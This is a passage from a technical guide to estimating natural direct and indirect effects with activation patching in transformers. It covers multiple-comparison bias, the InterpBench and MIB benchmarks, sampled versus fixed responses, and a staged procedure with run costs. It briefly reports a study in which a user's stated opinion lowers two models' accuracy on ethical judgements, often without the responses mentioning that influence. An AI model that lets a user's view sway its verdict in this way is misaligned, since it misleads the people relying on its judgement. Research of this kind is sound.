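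These results use a recovery score that sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This works well for a circuit that restores nearly all of the effect, but it can mislead for a single head. A head that recovers 0.3 of the effect on half the pairs and −0.3 on the other half has an average effect of zero but an average score of 0.15. The negative name movers would score close to zero on most pairs. Raw logit differences suit natural effects better, and Asiaee notes that other versions of the intervals can handle them under extra assumptions.

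The same framework lets researchers concentrate on the interventions most likely to fail. They draw each intervention from a mixture of the original distribution and one that favors suspected failures, then weight each result by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. The weighted average still estimates the original quantity. In tests on a small image classifier, confirming that an explanation was accurate took longer when sampling concentrated on likely failures.

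None of this corrects for picking the component with the best result. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a true effect of zero and their estimates were independent, the largest estimate would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. With s = 1.5, that is 0.12 logits for 1,000 pairs and 0.79 for 25. About seven of the 144 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The largest estimate also tends to be too high when the true effects differ, because a head is more likely to rank first if sampling error raised its estimate.

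The Bonferroni correction, which Asiaee recommends as a simple option, divides the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons. For 144 heads, it replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 3.58, which increases the half-width from 0.09 to 0.17 for 1,000 pairs. The correction limits false discoveries, but the largest estimate is still biased upward. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing heads on one set of prompts and estimating their effects on another. Selecting prompts by their results creates a similar bias, as in Vig and colleagues' filtered Winobias average.

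### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers can test their methods on a network whose mechanism they know. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which component performs each step. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, most of which come from such programs.

The compiled programs are unusually simple in that most have almost no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 compiled programs in the *InterpBench* repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

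This is because Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can interact with its bypass only if some later operation combines the component's output with another variable that also changes, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise the contributions add up, so denoising and noising give the same answer. A method that confuses the two indirect effects would pass on most of these programs but could fail badly on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where the rankings differ a great deal.

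The count covers the compiled programs, but the 86 trained models might have more interaction, because training doesn't have to keep variables in separate parts of the stream. *InterpBench* acknowledges that its models are very small and have one circuit each. It calls the benchmark a worst-case test because methods that fail on these models will not work on the most capable ones.

There is at least one apparent counterexample. *MIB* includes a model trained to perform the IOI task with a known circuit, and measures how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one. Exact edge patching did so 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. On the ordinary GPT-2 small, exact patching found circuits that matched the full model's behaviour as well as those from any other method. The two tests measure different things, and *MIB* used fewer examples for exact patching because it is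 slow, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter. But it suggests that failure on a model with a known circuit is not conclusive either.

Models with known mechanisms are most useful for checking software and approximations. A researcher can work out all four outcomes of a small program by hand and compare them with the patching code's results. The test should include a program in which two variables interact, because code that runs the wrong patch may still give the right answer when the effects are additive.

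### What MIB scores

*MIB* has two tracks. In the first, participants submit a ranking of a model's edges or components, or a set of circuits. The benchmark evaluates circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a matched prompt. With m for the logit difference, it scores each circuit by

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

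where "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. In the terms used here, 1 − f is the total indirect effect of everything outside the circuit, divided by the effect of replacing all components.

*MIB* summarises f over all circuit sizes in two ways. The area under the curve is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and the area between the curve and 1 is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. These goals can conflict. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later submissions, one of which had an area under the curve of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Circuits that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have an area of about 1, so the submitted circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer would have this effect.

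In the second track, participants propose where a model represents a variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. The benchmark patches that representation and checks whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

Neither track tests how accurately a method estimates the size of a component's natural effect. Multiplying every importance score by ten leaves the ranking and the resulting circuits unchanged. Participants also don't have to report the pure effect, the total effect and the interaction separately, or give uncertainty intervals for them. A high score is therefore good evidence that a method can find useful circuits, but weak evidence that its estimates of individual effects are accurate.

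The benchmark keeps a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This guards against methods that work only for familiar names. However, the private set for one multiple-choice task has only 50 questions, and the published tables give no confidence intervals, so a difference between scores of 0.07 and 0.08 on that task is weak evidence that one method is better.

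One submission removed edges whose average effect kept changing sign across bootstrap samples, and made two other changes to how edges are selected. On IOI, the resulting circuits were among the closest to the full models. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges acts as a kind of regularisation. It also risks discarding edges that have large but opposite effects on different prompts.

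### Sampled text and fixed responses

When a model writes a long answer by picking tokens at random, the researcher has to decide what to hold constant between runs.

One option is to use the same random draws in all four runs. At each position, the sampler adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to every token's logit and picks the token with the highest total, so each token is chosen with the probability the model assigns it. The four runs then give a natural effect for that prompt pair and set of draws, and the researcher averages these effects over pairs and draws.

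For n pairs with k sets of draws each, the squared standard error is

variance between pairs / n + variance between draws / (n × k)

If both variances are 1, using 1,000 pairs with one set of draws each gives a standard error of 0.045. Using 100 pairs with ten sets each requires the same number of runs but gives 0.105. New prompts therefore usually reduce the standard error more than new draws do.

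Even with shared random draws, two runs can sample different tokens. After that, the fiftieth word of one answer may be unrelated to the fiftieth word of the other, so exchanging activations between them makes little sense. Patching only at positions in the prompt avoids this problem.

The other option is to fix the response and measure how probable it is under each condition. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* to study how a user's opinion influences a model's reasoning. They gave two models descriptions of ethical conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. One version of each prompt added that the user thought so. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Gemma's responses rarely mentioned the user's opinion, so reading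 them would not reveal much about its influence.

Im and colleagues ran each response under both prompts and compared the predicted probabilities at every token. They then exchanged activations at the final question and at "filler" tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation. The exchange removed 16.2% of the difference between the predictions in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, several times as much as patching the same number of random positions. They calculated intervals by resampling whole prompts, which is correct because tokens in the same response are not independent.

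Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a kind of distance between probability distributions, so it does not divide into direct, indirect and interaction effects in the usual way. A researcher who wants those effects could score each of the four runs by the log probability of the fixed response, the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A score even closer to the logit difference is the log probability of the response written under the clean prompt minus that of the response written under the reference prompt.

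Fixing the response also changes which effect is estimated. Suppose the user's opinion makes a model write a different second sentence, and that sentence leads it to a different verdict. Fixing the response blocks this route because it holds the earlier text, which is a mediator, at a chosen value, as in a controlled direct effect. This suits questions about how the prompt affects each prediction, given what the model has already written. For questions about the model's final answer, shared draws are a better fit because they include the route through the text.

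### A procedure for estimating natural effects

The following procedure applies to a single network, with attention heads as the example.

1. State the population and the change of prompt, such as switching the subject from singular to plural in sentences from 40 listed templates. Divide the templates into a search set and a test set before patching anything.
2. Define the mediator exactly. State whether it is the head's output or its attention weights, and at which token positions.
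3. Choose the metric, normally a logit difference. For longer outputs, choose between shared draws and fixed responses.
4. Run a small pilot to estimate s, then choose the sample size. For a half-width of h, this is (1.96 × s / h)² pairs, or 865 for s = 1.5 and h = 0.1. Use more if the effect varies between templates.
5. Run the four conditions on every pair: both ordinary runs, the clean activation in the reference run, and the reference activation in the clean run. Also replace some activations with themselves, which should leave the score unchanged. Checking that the effects add up to the total effect is not a useful test, because they always do, even if the code runs the wrong patch.
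6. For each pair, calculate the pure and total indirect effects, the natural direct effect and the interaction. Report the average, interval and standard deviation of each, in the metric's own units.
7. Shortlist the heads for which either indirect effect is large in the search set, whatever its sign. Estimate their effects again in the test set, and report those estimates.
8. Check that the patched runs resemble normal computation, for example by testing whether the effect depends on later neurons leaving their usual ranges.
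9. Report the results for each held-out template as well as the overall average.

The last step matters most if someone plans to use the result to control the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit on one sentence and patched it to encourage plural verbs, but the same patch encouraged singular verbs on another sentence.

### The cost for 144 heads

Measuring both indirect effects for every head in GPT-2 small takes two ordinary runs and 288 patched runs per prompt pair, or 290,000 runs for 1,000 pairs. These runs also give the natural direct effects and interactions.

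Single-head measurements can still miss a mechanism. Suppose three heads carry the same signal, and the model needs the signal from at least two of them to answer correctly. Noising one head leaves two intact, so the answer stays right. Denoising one head restores the signal in only that head, so the answer stays wrong. Both indirect effects are zero for all three heads, and so is each head's interaction with its bypass. Noising two heads together would make the answer wrong and reveal the mechanism.

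There are 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing every pair in one direction takes 10,296 additional runs for each prompt pair, about 35 times as many as the single-head measurements. Denoising every pair as well would take another 10,296. Testing so many pairs also makes chance findings more likely, and the Bonferroni correction would raise the critical value from 1.96 to about 4.6.

A staged study costs much less:

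| Stage | Runs per prompt pair | Prompt pairs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure all 144 heads in both directions | 290 | 200 | 58,000 |
| Measure 20 shortlisted heads on new prompts | 42 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Noise every pair of shortlisted heads | 190 | 1,000 | 190,000 |

The total is 290,000 runs, the same as measuring all the heads individually on 1,000 prompt pairs. But the shortlist would leave out the three heads in the example, since none of them has an effect alone. A researcher could look for such mechanisms by noising all 10,296 pairs of heads on 50 prompt pairs from the search set, then testing any large cross-interactions on new prompts. The noising would add 514,800 runs.
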